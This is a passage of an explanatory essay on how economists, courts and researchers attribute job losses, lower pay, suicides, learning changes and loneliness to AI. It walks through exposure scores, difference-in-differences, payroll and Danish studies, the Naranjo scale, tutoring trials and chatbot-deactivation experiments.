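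To make such comparisons, researchers need an occupational exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or how much of it people already do with AI. Most scores start from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, which lists 20 to 30 tasks for the average occupation.

One widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Human experts and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes, either alone or with extra software built around it. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks. Eight qualify with the model alone, eight more need the extra software, and four don't qualify. The occupation scores 40 percent if the software-dependent tasks count for nothing, 60 percent if they count half, and 80 percent if they count fully. *GPTs are GPTs* reports all three versions, once with human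 ratings and once with GPT-4's, so every occupation has six scores.

Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Anthropic and Microsoft instead match usage data from Claude and Copilot to tasks or work activities. Users' tasks don't reliably indicate their occupations, so a shopkeeper who asks Claude to draft a supplier contract may raise the score for lawyers.

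In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five scores into four categories. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Within each source, BLS ranks every occupation by the share of occupations that score lower.
2. It predicts missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. This affects 211 of 4,155 ranks.
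3. It takes the median of the three ranks based on what AI could do, and separately the median of the two based on usage data.
4. A clustering algorithm uses these two numbers to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high.

The categories are useful for comparing occupations but can't show growth in the amount of work AI can do. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, all the ranks would stay the same. The three theoretical scores are also based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

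BLS stresses that its categories are not forecasts of employment. According to TechInformed, it places 206 occupations in its "very high" category, including customer-service representatives and web developers. BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 percent for customer-service representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers.

### How far the scores disagree

Scores that measure similar things agree fairly well. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a score for language models and the ability-based score by Felten and colleagues. The score that *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) built from language models' ratings correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with other scores for generative AI, but at −0.58 with a well-known estimate of automation risk by Frey and Osborne and at −0.47 with a score for robots.

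Agreement is weaker between measures of what AI could do and measures of what people use it for. Across 756 occupations, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between the score from *GPTs are GPTs* and Anthropic's usage score, so one accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in the other. This correlation probably overstates their agreement, because Anthropic counts a task only if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it as one that AI could speed up.

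The newer scores also share a weakness that these correlations can't reveal. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that older automation scores tend to be higher in low-paid occupations, and newer AI scores in well-paid ones. An "exposed" occupation is therefore usually a fairly well-paid office job. If something other than AI reduces office employment, all the newer scores will make the decline look like an effect of AI.

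### Difference-in-differences

The standard way to compare two groups over time is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 94 while employment in other occupations falls from 100 to 98. The effect is (94 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −4. The comparison removes the two points that both groups lost, for example because of a weak economy.

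With many occupations and years, researchers usually estimate the same quantity with a regression:

employment = occupation effect + year effect + δ × (exposed × after) + error

The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences between occupations, such as there being more nurses than astronomers. The year effect accounts for changes common to all occupations in a given year. "Exposed × after" equals 1 for exposed occupations once AI has arrived and 0 otherwise, so δ is the estimated effect, which is −4 in the example.

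The estimate is correct only if three assumptions hold. The most important is parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Suppose exposed occupations had already been losing three points relative to the others in each earlier period of the same length, and would have lost another three without AI. Then only one of the four points can be attributed to AI. Researchers can check whether earlier trends were parallel, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without AI.

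The second assumption is that AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose AI eliminates two of the 100 exposed jobs and both workers find jobs in the comparison group. Exposed employment falls to 98 and the comparison group's rises to 102. The formula again gives −4, although AI eliminated only two jobs and total employment hasn't changed. The formula can also underestimate job losses. If AI eliminates 5 percent of the jobs in every occupation, the formula gives zero.

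The analyst must also choose the right starting date. Most studies use November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but few employers can have reorganised their work within weeks. If an effect began only in 2025, averaging it over the period since 2022 would understate it. If employers started hiring less in the spring of 2022 for some other reason, the formula would count the part of that slowdown that came after November as an effect of AI.

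### Young workers in American payroll records

The most prominent evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divide occupations into five groups, mainly by the GPT-4 version of the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*.

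Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among workers over 25 or in the workforce as a whole. Total employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent across the sample.

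The 19 percent measures a shortfall against assumed growth, not the share of jobs lost. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 these numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment had fallen by only two. The shortfall is about 12 jobs because the comparison assumes that the more exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, as the less exposed ones did. If some of the young people who took the four additional jobs would otherwise have gone into the more exposed occupations, the comparison counts them twice, once in the decline of those occupations and once in the growth assumed for them.

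The headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The team now prefers a simpler measure, by which the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025. The gap therefore widened by four points in eleven months, not by six, as a comparison with the earlier 13 percent would imply. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the series on its public *Canaries dashboard*.

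Two findings are particularly consistent with an effect of AI. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of this use, compared with about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30. Occupations where people use Claude more as an assistant showed no similar decline.

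But the pattern is much weaker in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's records. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. In education, health and public administration, however, the survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations, while ADP shows it growing slightly slower. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, it would be unwise to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

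### Scandinavian records

Danish researchers can link surveys about AI use to government records of earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that workers reported productivity benefits. Yet its difference-in-differences estimates show no effect on earnings or recorded hours at either the worker or the workplace level.

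Their earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes surveys of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. According to the abstract, the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. The team also found no effect among intensive users, early adopters or people in early-career jobs.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with others that did not, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. If every accounting firm hired fewer graduates because it expected AI to do junior work, firms with and without chatbots would show the same decline, and the Danish comparison would find no effect. A survey of accountants would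 also miss graduates who never got a job. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the Danish study, acknowledges that early-career jobs have declined in exposed occupations.

The dates also differ, and a result from two years after adoption began can't rule out an effect that appeared in 2025 or 2026. But timing is not the whole explanation, because the gap in ADP's records was already large by 2024.

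*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, examines employers' decisions more directly by linking a survey of firms' AI adoption to records of everyone those firms employ. This lets it track what happens to jobs and wages after a firm adopts AI. Denmark suits this research because 41 percent of its firms use AI, about twice the EU average. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms are more likely to adopt it, adoption will seem to create jobs even if it destroys some.

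A Norwegian study by Facius and Iacono uses a longer record, going back to 2015. An account published by the university NTNU describes a tendency towards fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but the effect is too small to be statistically significant. The result is compatible with no effect or with a modest version of the American effect.

### National totals and missing jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the overall mix of occupations is changing. It uses the US household survey and compares the years since ChatGPT's release with earlier periods in which computers and the internet spread. The measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix:

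change in mix = ½ × sum of the changes in each occupation's share, ignoring signs

If office work falls from 30 to 28 percent of employment and care work rises from 10 to 12 percent, the occupational mix has changed by two percentage points. In October 2025, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at the Budget Lab and Brookings found no discernible disruption of the labour market since ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this result as consistent with their own finding that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale.

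The Yale measure would probably miss a decline confined to young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and their share in exposed occupations fell by about five percentage points. That would change the overall occupational mix by at most half a percentage point, even if nothing offset it.

The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US published a much larger figure in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, with about 31.9 million jobs instead of about 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs expected from the trend that did not exist even then.

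The counterfactual here is a line on a chart rather than a comparison group, and small changes to the line can greatly change the estimated gap. If the line's growth rate is too high by 0.2 percentage points a year, the error over seven years is roughly 470,000 jobs, almost a third of the gap. Even a perfect line would show only that employment had departed from it, not why. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had likewise linked the decline to over-hiring and streamlining as well as automation.

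The same report provides more informative evidence about AI by comparing industries that use it widely with the broader economy. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in those industries was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. This fits the hiring slowdown in ADP's records, although postings are not hires.

### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

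AI could also reduce what people earn without reducing how many people work. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Occupations counted as highly exposed if they scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's usage-based index. The study found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in these occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment.

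The wording is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok presumably mean that pay is around 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. If they meant that wage growth had slowed by 6.7 percent, someone on $70,000 whose pay had been growing by 2 percent a year would lose less than $100 a year.

That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little relationship between AI exposure and base pay, although their data leave out bonuses and overtime. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings in Denmark, including in occupations with flexible pay.

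Edlich and Slok's results for subgroups are another reason for caution. They estimate a decline of 24.3 percent for service workers and no significant effect for top earners. Few service occupations involve much use of Claude, so a handful of occupations may account for the estimate for service workers. A decline that large within about two years should also be easy to find in payroll records, but nobody seems to have confirmed it there.

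### Testing the rival explanations

Several other changes could each have reduced hiring of young office workers at about the same time as AI. Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent it. Remote work had made it easier to move office jobs abroad.

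Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adding controls to a comparison of occupations. The table shows how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records since 2018, changed in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Control | Relative change (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
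|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and college share together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost nothing in this test. The control is imperfect because it is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction. However, the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The same team had argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect total employment but poorly explain a decline concentrated among entry-level workers. Data from countries whose rates moved at different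 times could provide a better test.

Pandemic over-hiring is a more serious alternative explanation. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 came afterwards. The decline was roughly five points a year both before and after the release, so anyone who assumes that the earlier decline would have continued without AI would find no effect of AI.

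But the decline went on for more than three years, and if over-hiring was the only cause, it should have stopped once the boom had reversed. A slower-moving cause that began before ChatGPT, such as remote work or worse schooling during the pandemic, could explain this better. To separate the effects of over-hiring and AI, researchers could check whether firms that had hired normally in 2020 and 2021 reduced junior hiring just as much.

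The tax change should mainly have affected programmers and technology companies. Excluding computer occupations barely changed the estimate, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. The tax change may still have reduced employment among young programmers, but it can't explain the decline in other occupations.

Offshoring is harder to test because ADP's data cover only workers in the United States. Employment of young workers also fell in exposed occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, which makes offshoring unlikely as the main cause, though it remains plausible for software development. Companies' headcounts by country and occupation could settle the question, since a firm that moves junior work abroad rather than automating it would hire more young people there.

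Studies disagree on how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with ADP's data and found that the link remained, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the data.

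Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half, but it is also the hardest control to interpret. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But AI may threaten graduates' jobs because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect along with the confounding. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the most and least exposed groups also barely overlap in education, and more data of the same kind won't solve this.

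Better data would show which firms use AI, for which work and since when, linked to the age and occupation of everyone they hire. ADP's records include data on workers but identify firms only anonymously, so the team could not match them to AI adoption. The team compared states instead and found the steepest decline where people use Claude most. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with many Claude users probably also have many technology companies. A more convincing study would compare firms that received the same AI tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

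### What employers say about layoffs

One way to attribute job cuts to AI is to use the reasons employers give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by stated reason. AI is one of these reasons, and newspapers often report the total for AI as the number of jobs lost to it.

Counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI can overstate how many jobs AI has replaced, because an employer's stated reason does not show what would have happened without AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Other companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later, or because they need the money for data centres. In these last two cases, AI influences the decision but has not taken over the work.

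The count also misses jobs that disappear without a layoff. Suppose a call centre with 1,000 workers normally replaces the 200 who leave each year, but replaces only 50 after it introduces an AI agent. A year later, it has 150 fewer workers and has announced no layoffs. If another company cuts 150 jobs because of weak sales and blames AI, the count for the two companies has the right total, 150, but assigns all the losses to the wrong company.

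The hiring data suggest that such omissions are large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline for young workers came from reduced hiring, and Gartner's survey of customer-service leaders found that twice as many leaders were shrinking their staff through departures as were making or planning layoffs because of AI. Other job losses are even less direct. If a publisher starts translating its books with AI, its translation agency may dismiss staff and give "loss of a client" as the reason.

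Unemployment insurance claims provide evidence of layoffs that doesn't depend on employers' explanations. A 2026 study of Californian claims by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. But graduates who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance, and employers don't announce when they don't hire someone, so both sources can miss a drop in entry-level hiring.

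## How can harms to people and public life be attributed to AI?

Economists who study AI and employment can start from payroll records, but no comparable records show who became lonelier, learned less at school or believed a false story because of AI. Researchers have to collect most of that evidence themselves, and courts often have to rule on individual cases before that evidence exists.

### Did AI cause this event?

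Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a firm's accounts, the agent caused the loss because the firm would otherwise still have them. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two agents independently order the deletion, the accounts would have been lost even if only one of them had done so, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Courts can avoid this result by considering whether each agent was a substantial factor in the loss.

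Doctors have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug, because the illness might have come anyway. They often answer with a grade instead of a yes or no. The World Health Organization's system for suspected drug reactions has four main grades, from "certain" to "unlikely", and two more for reports with too little information. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, adds up points from ten questions, including these six:

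| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports link the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 |

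The other four questions deal with placebos, drug levels in the blood, dose and the patient's earlier reactions. Unknown answers score 0. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, a possible cause if it is 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause if it is lower.

This scale was not designed for chatbots, but it gives an idea of how a chatbot case would score. Suppose someone with long-standing depression dies by suicide after months of chatbot use. The timing scores 2 points, the official record of the death scores 1, and the depression, as a possible alternative cause, scores −1. The total is 2, or "possible". If the person had no history of depression and there was no other explanation, the total would be 5, or "probable". The case could not realistically reach "definite", because some of the best evidence about a drug comes from stopping and restarting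 it, which is impossible after a death.

### The probability of causation

Grades are not probabilities. An expert can calculate a probability if researchers know the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of a harm among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that in one year, some harm occurs to 10 of every 100,000 people who don't use a product and 15 of every 100,000 similar people who do. The relative risk is 1.5, and the probability that the product caused any one user's harm is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. The product caused five of the 15 cases among users, but nobody can tell which five. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, which means a relative risk above 2. A court that relied on this calculation alone would therefore reject all 15 claims, including the five valid ones.

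The formula assumes that the relative risk reflects causation. If people who were already unwell are more likely to use the product, one third is too high. The formula also assumes that the person in the case resembles the average person in the study, but the risk for a 14-year-old may be very different from the risk for a 40-year-old.

The formula also assumes that the product never prevents the harm. Suppose it prevents four of the ten cases that would have happened without it and causes nine others. Users still have 15 cases and the relative risk is still 1.5, but the product caused nine of the 15, or 60 percent. This could easily apply to chatbots, which may comfort some people in a crisis and endanger others. Finally, the formula can miss harm that the product only brings forward. If the product makes someone fall ill in March instead of December, a yearly count contains no extra case.

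### A death after conversations with a chatbot

Mengesha and colleagues mention several widely reported suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Plaintiffs later claimed in lawsuits that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. For such a claim, the natural counterfactual is the same person talking to a safer chatbot rather than to no chatbot. The choice of counterfactual can change whether a death is attributed to the chatbot, because someone might have died even without a chatbot but survived if a safer one had put them in touch with a crisis line.

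The company can observe most of the AI's part in the case, because it can read the messages and look up which version of the model wrote them and whether its safety filters raised a warning. Relatives with access to the account can read the messages, but not the warnings. If the company has kept the models, an expert could replay the conversation with a safer version to find out how it would have answered, but not how the person would have reacted.

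There seems to be no reliable estimate of the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users, and it would be very hard to get one. OpenAI's estimate of how many users have conversations about suicide doesn't help, because it includes no comparison with non-users. If 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, roughly the US rate, a one-year trial would need about 560,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5.

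Courts in drug cases can at least draw on the trials that manufacturers run before selling a drug. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, and that many people use general-purpose chatbots for their health instead.

### Cyberattacks and influence campaigns

After a cyberattack, evidence of AI use is often split between the victim and the AI provider. The victim has the fake email or malicious program, but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The provider has the attacker's requests, but may not know whom the attacker targeted. If the malicious program contains the same unusual error as one the provider's model wrote the day before, the victim and provider could link the attack to the model by comparing records. If the attacker ran an open-weight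 model on a private computer, no provider has records to compare.

Proof that an attacker used AI doesn't show that the attack depended on it. Without AI, the attacker might have written the same email by hand, or attacked only ten firms instead of 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to propaganda. Suppose an office that used to write 200 posts a day now publishes 2,000 with AI. A model wrote all 2,000, but only 1,800 are extra. If the social network shows the office's posts to the same 10,000 people either way, the extra posts may hardly matter. To claim that AI changed an election, an investigator would also need to know who saw the posts and whether they voted differently as a result. The network records who saw each post, but there is no similar record of how each person voted because ballots are secret.

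### When hardly anyone is unexposed

Calculating a relative risk requires comparing people exposed to AI with people who are not, and unexposed people are becoming rare. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 82 percent of whom had used AI to look up information. The other 18 percent are a poor comparison group because they may have less money or worse internet access, and they still have classmates and teachers who use AI.

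Researchers can create a comparison group by assigning AI at random. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, explains that education needs randomized trials because every instructor is now experimenting with AI in some way, and their choices depend on who they are, where they work and what they teach. If enthusiastic teachers adopt AI first, their students may do better because of the teachers rather than the AI.

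Four large trials reported in 2026 tested AI in education. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes Google's trial of its Gemini model in mathematics lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied a tutor at a large US public university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors built for their own classes.

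| Setting | Students | What the AI group received | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary schools | 1,763 in 48 classrooms | Gemini in about half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Test scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, middle schools | Pupils in remedial mathematics at 18 schools | Khan Academy with Khanmigo over two years | Test scores up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
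| One US university | 2,379 with 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor built into the course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |
| 19 universities | 7,200 over three semesters | Whatever AI tools their instructors designed | Learning improved; engagement unchanged |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 60 percent of it. The loss at the US university would move a student from the middle of the class to above only about 36 percent of it.

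### Why the tutor trials disagree

Random assignment shows that the package a school received caused the change, but not which part of it did. In Tennessee, pupils received Khan Academy's exercises and the AI tutor together. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about as large as earlier research predicts for the exercises alone. Pupils also rarely used the tutor; the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A third group that used Khan Academy without the tutor would have shown directly how much the AI added.

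The comparison groups differed too. Many pupils in the Tennessee comparison group practised with other mathematics software, so the trial didn't compare AI with no technology. At universities, students without access to the official tutor can still open ChatGPT, so a trial there may measure only the effect of adding one more AI tool.

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned and led the lessons, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2 percent of its messages. Ghahramani equates the gain over eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large partly because typical progress there is slow, at an implied rate of about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Ghahramani gives a higher figure, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for classes whose teachers used Gemini as much as planned. This is weaker evidence, because teachers who follow a demanding plan may be better teachers in other ways.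 Google was also testing its own product, although it registered the trial in advance.

The negative result comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues found a smaller drop of 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The study had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders could have affected the result. But students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. This could explain the lower grades if the tutor replaced exercises that helped students learn. Lower participation could also directly reduce grades in courses that give marks for it.

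Differences between research teams probably don't explain the conflict. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts two studies of AI tutors by one researcher. One found tentative evidence of benefits for struggling middle schoolers, while the other found that an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

The same trial can even show a benefit or a harm depending on which outcome is measured. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided the harm.

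These trials are therefore most useful for finding out which ways of using AI help, and averaging them into one "effect of AI on learning" would be a mistake. Even findings about particular uses go out of date. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, and later redesigned it again because pupils weren't seeking its help. A school that buys it now gets a different product from the one most pupils in the trial used.

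### Bans and outages

Researchers can't randomly assign a whole country to go without AI, but governments and technical failures sometimes cut off access to it suddenly. Researchers call such a loss of access a natural experiment if the people affected had no say in it and a similar group kept its access.

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. It found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time.

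A later paper by the same pair, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and had different results. During the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result was therefore a poor basis for claims about programmers in general.

Even a clean result would measure the effect of suddenly losing a tool, which can differ from the effect of never having had it. A student who has relied on a chatbot for two years may write a bad essay during an outage, but this doesn't show that the student would be a bad writer if chatbots had never existed. And because most outages last only hours, people can put off the work.

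Natural experiments are even weaker for rare harms. If a country has about 300 suicides a month, chance alone can easily move the monthly count by 34 in either direction, so a month-long ban would have to change the count by more than a tenth to be noticeable. Natural experiments work better for outcomes that people produce in large numbers every day, such as code, homework or search queries.

### Does AI make young people lonely?

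In the Gallup survey, 33 percent of young people had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI companions may make people lonely, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that loneliness may instead lead people to AI, or that other circumstances may explain both.

Reverse causation alone could produce a large gap in loneliness between AI companion users and non-users. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and AI has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely ones turn to AI for company, compared with a quarter of the rest. That makes 150 users who are lonely and 175 who are not, so about 33 percent of the group use AI as a companion, as in Gallup's survey. Among users, 46 percent are lonely, compared with 22 percent of non-users.

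A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can help to separate the two directions. An analyst can fit two equations:

later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier AI companionship

later AI companionship = d + e × earlier AI companionship + f × earlier loneliness

If c is positive, people who used AI companions more became lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. If f is positive, lonelier people went on to use AI companions more. Both can be true. But a panel can't rule out a third cause. For example, moving to a new town could lead a teenager to start using a companion in the spring and also make them feel loneliest in the autumn.

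In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn suggest that both processes may be at work, but they advise against strong conclusions because the analysis was exploratory. Their caution seems right, since the direction of the relationship depended on the measure.

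Panel studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and only 439 of them took part in a second survey about a year later. According to the paper's full title, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing users, but such a correction depends on assumptions about how those users would have answered. If users who had grown happier were more likely to skip the second survey, the results would look too negative.

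### Paying people to stop

A trial can settle the direction of causation by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a comparison group, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and participants earned $40 a week for abstaining.

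Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Because the team assigned participants to groups at random, reverse causation can't explain the difference. The result is surprising because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of conversation topics. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

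But the effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or general well-being, and no larger benefit for people who spent more time with AI each day. The latter finding counts against the idea that AI takes time away from friends. Giving up AI may have worked partly by getting people away from their screens, as some participants suggested.

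Uneven dropout is another concern, because about a quarter of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with a seventh of the 14-day group. By rough arithmetic, the one-day group's dropouts would have cancelled the effect only if they had become about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, which is possible but a large difference. The more important limit is that the participants gave up AI while everyone around them kept using it. If a whole school stopped, students might ask one another for help much more often, and the effect could be larger.

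Zhao and colleagues expect such experiments to become more important because people who have never used AI are getting harder to find. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial that assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways for four weeks. The trial compared text with voice, and personal conversations with impersonal ones, and found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness. Because everyone used a chatbot, it couldn't show what would have happened without one.

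### How much text does AI write?

For harms to public life, researchers can sometimes study documents instead of people. Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can use a sudden rise in those words to estimate how much of a body of text was written with AI, even if they can't tell which individual documents were.

The calculation works like the correction for a classifier's errors in usage data. The word's normal frequency takes the place of the false alarm rate, and its frequency in AI-assisted documents takes the place of the detection rate. If a word would normally appear in 2 percent of documents but appears in 10 percent, and AI-assisted documents contain it 42 percent of the time, the share written with AI is:

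(10% − 2%) / (42% − 2%) = 20%

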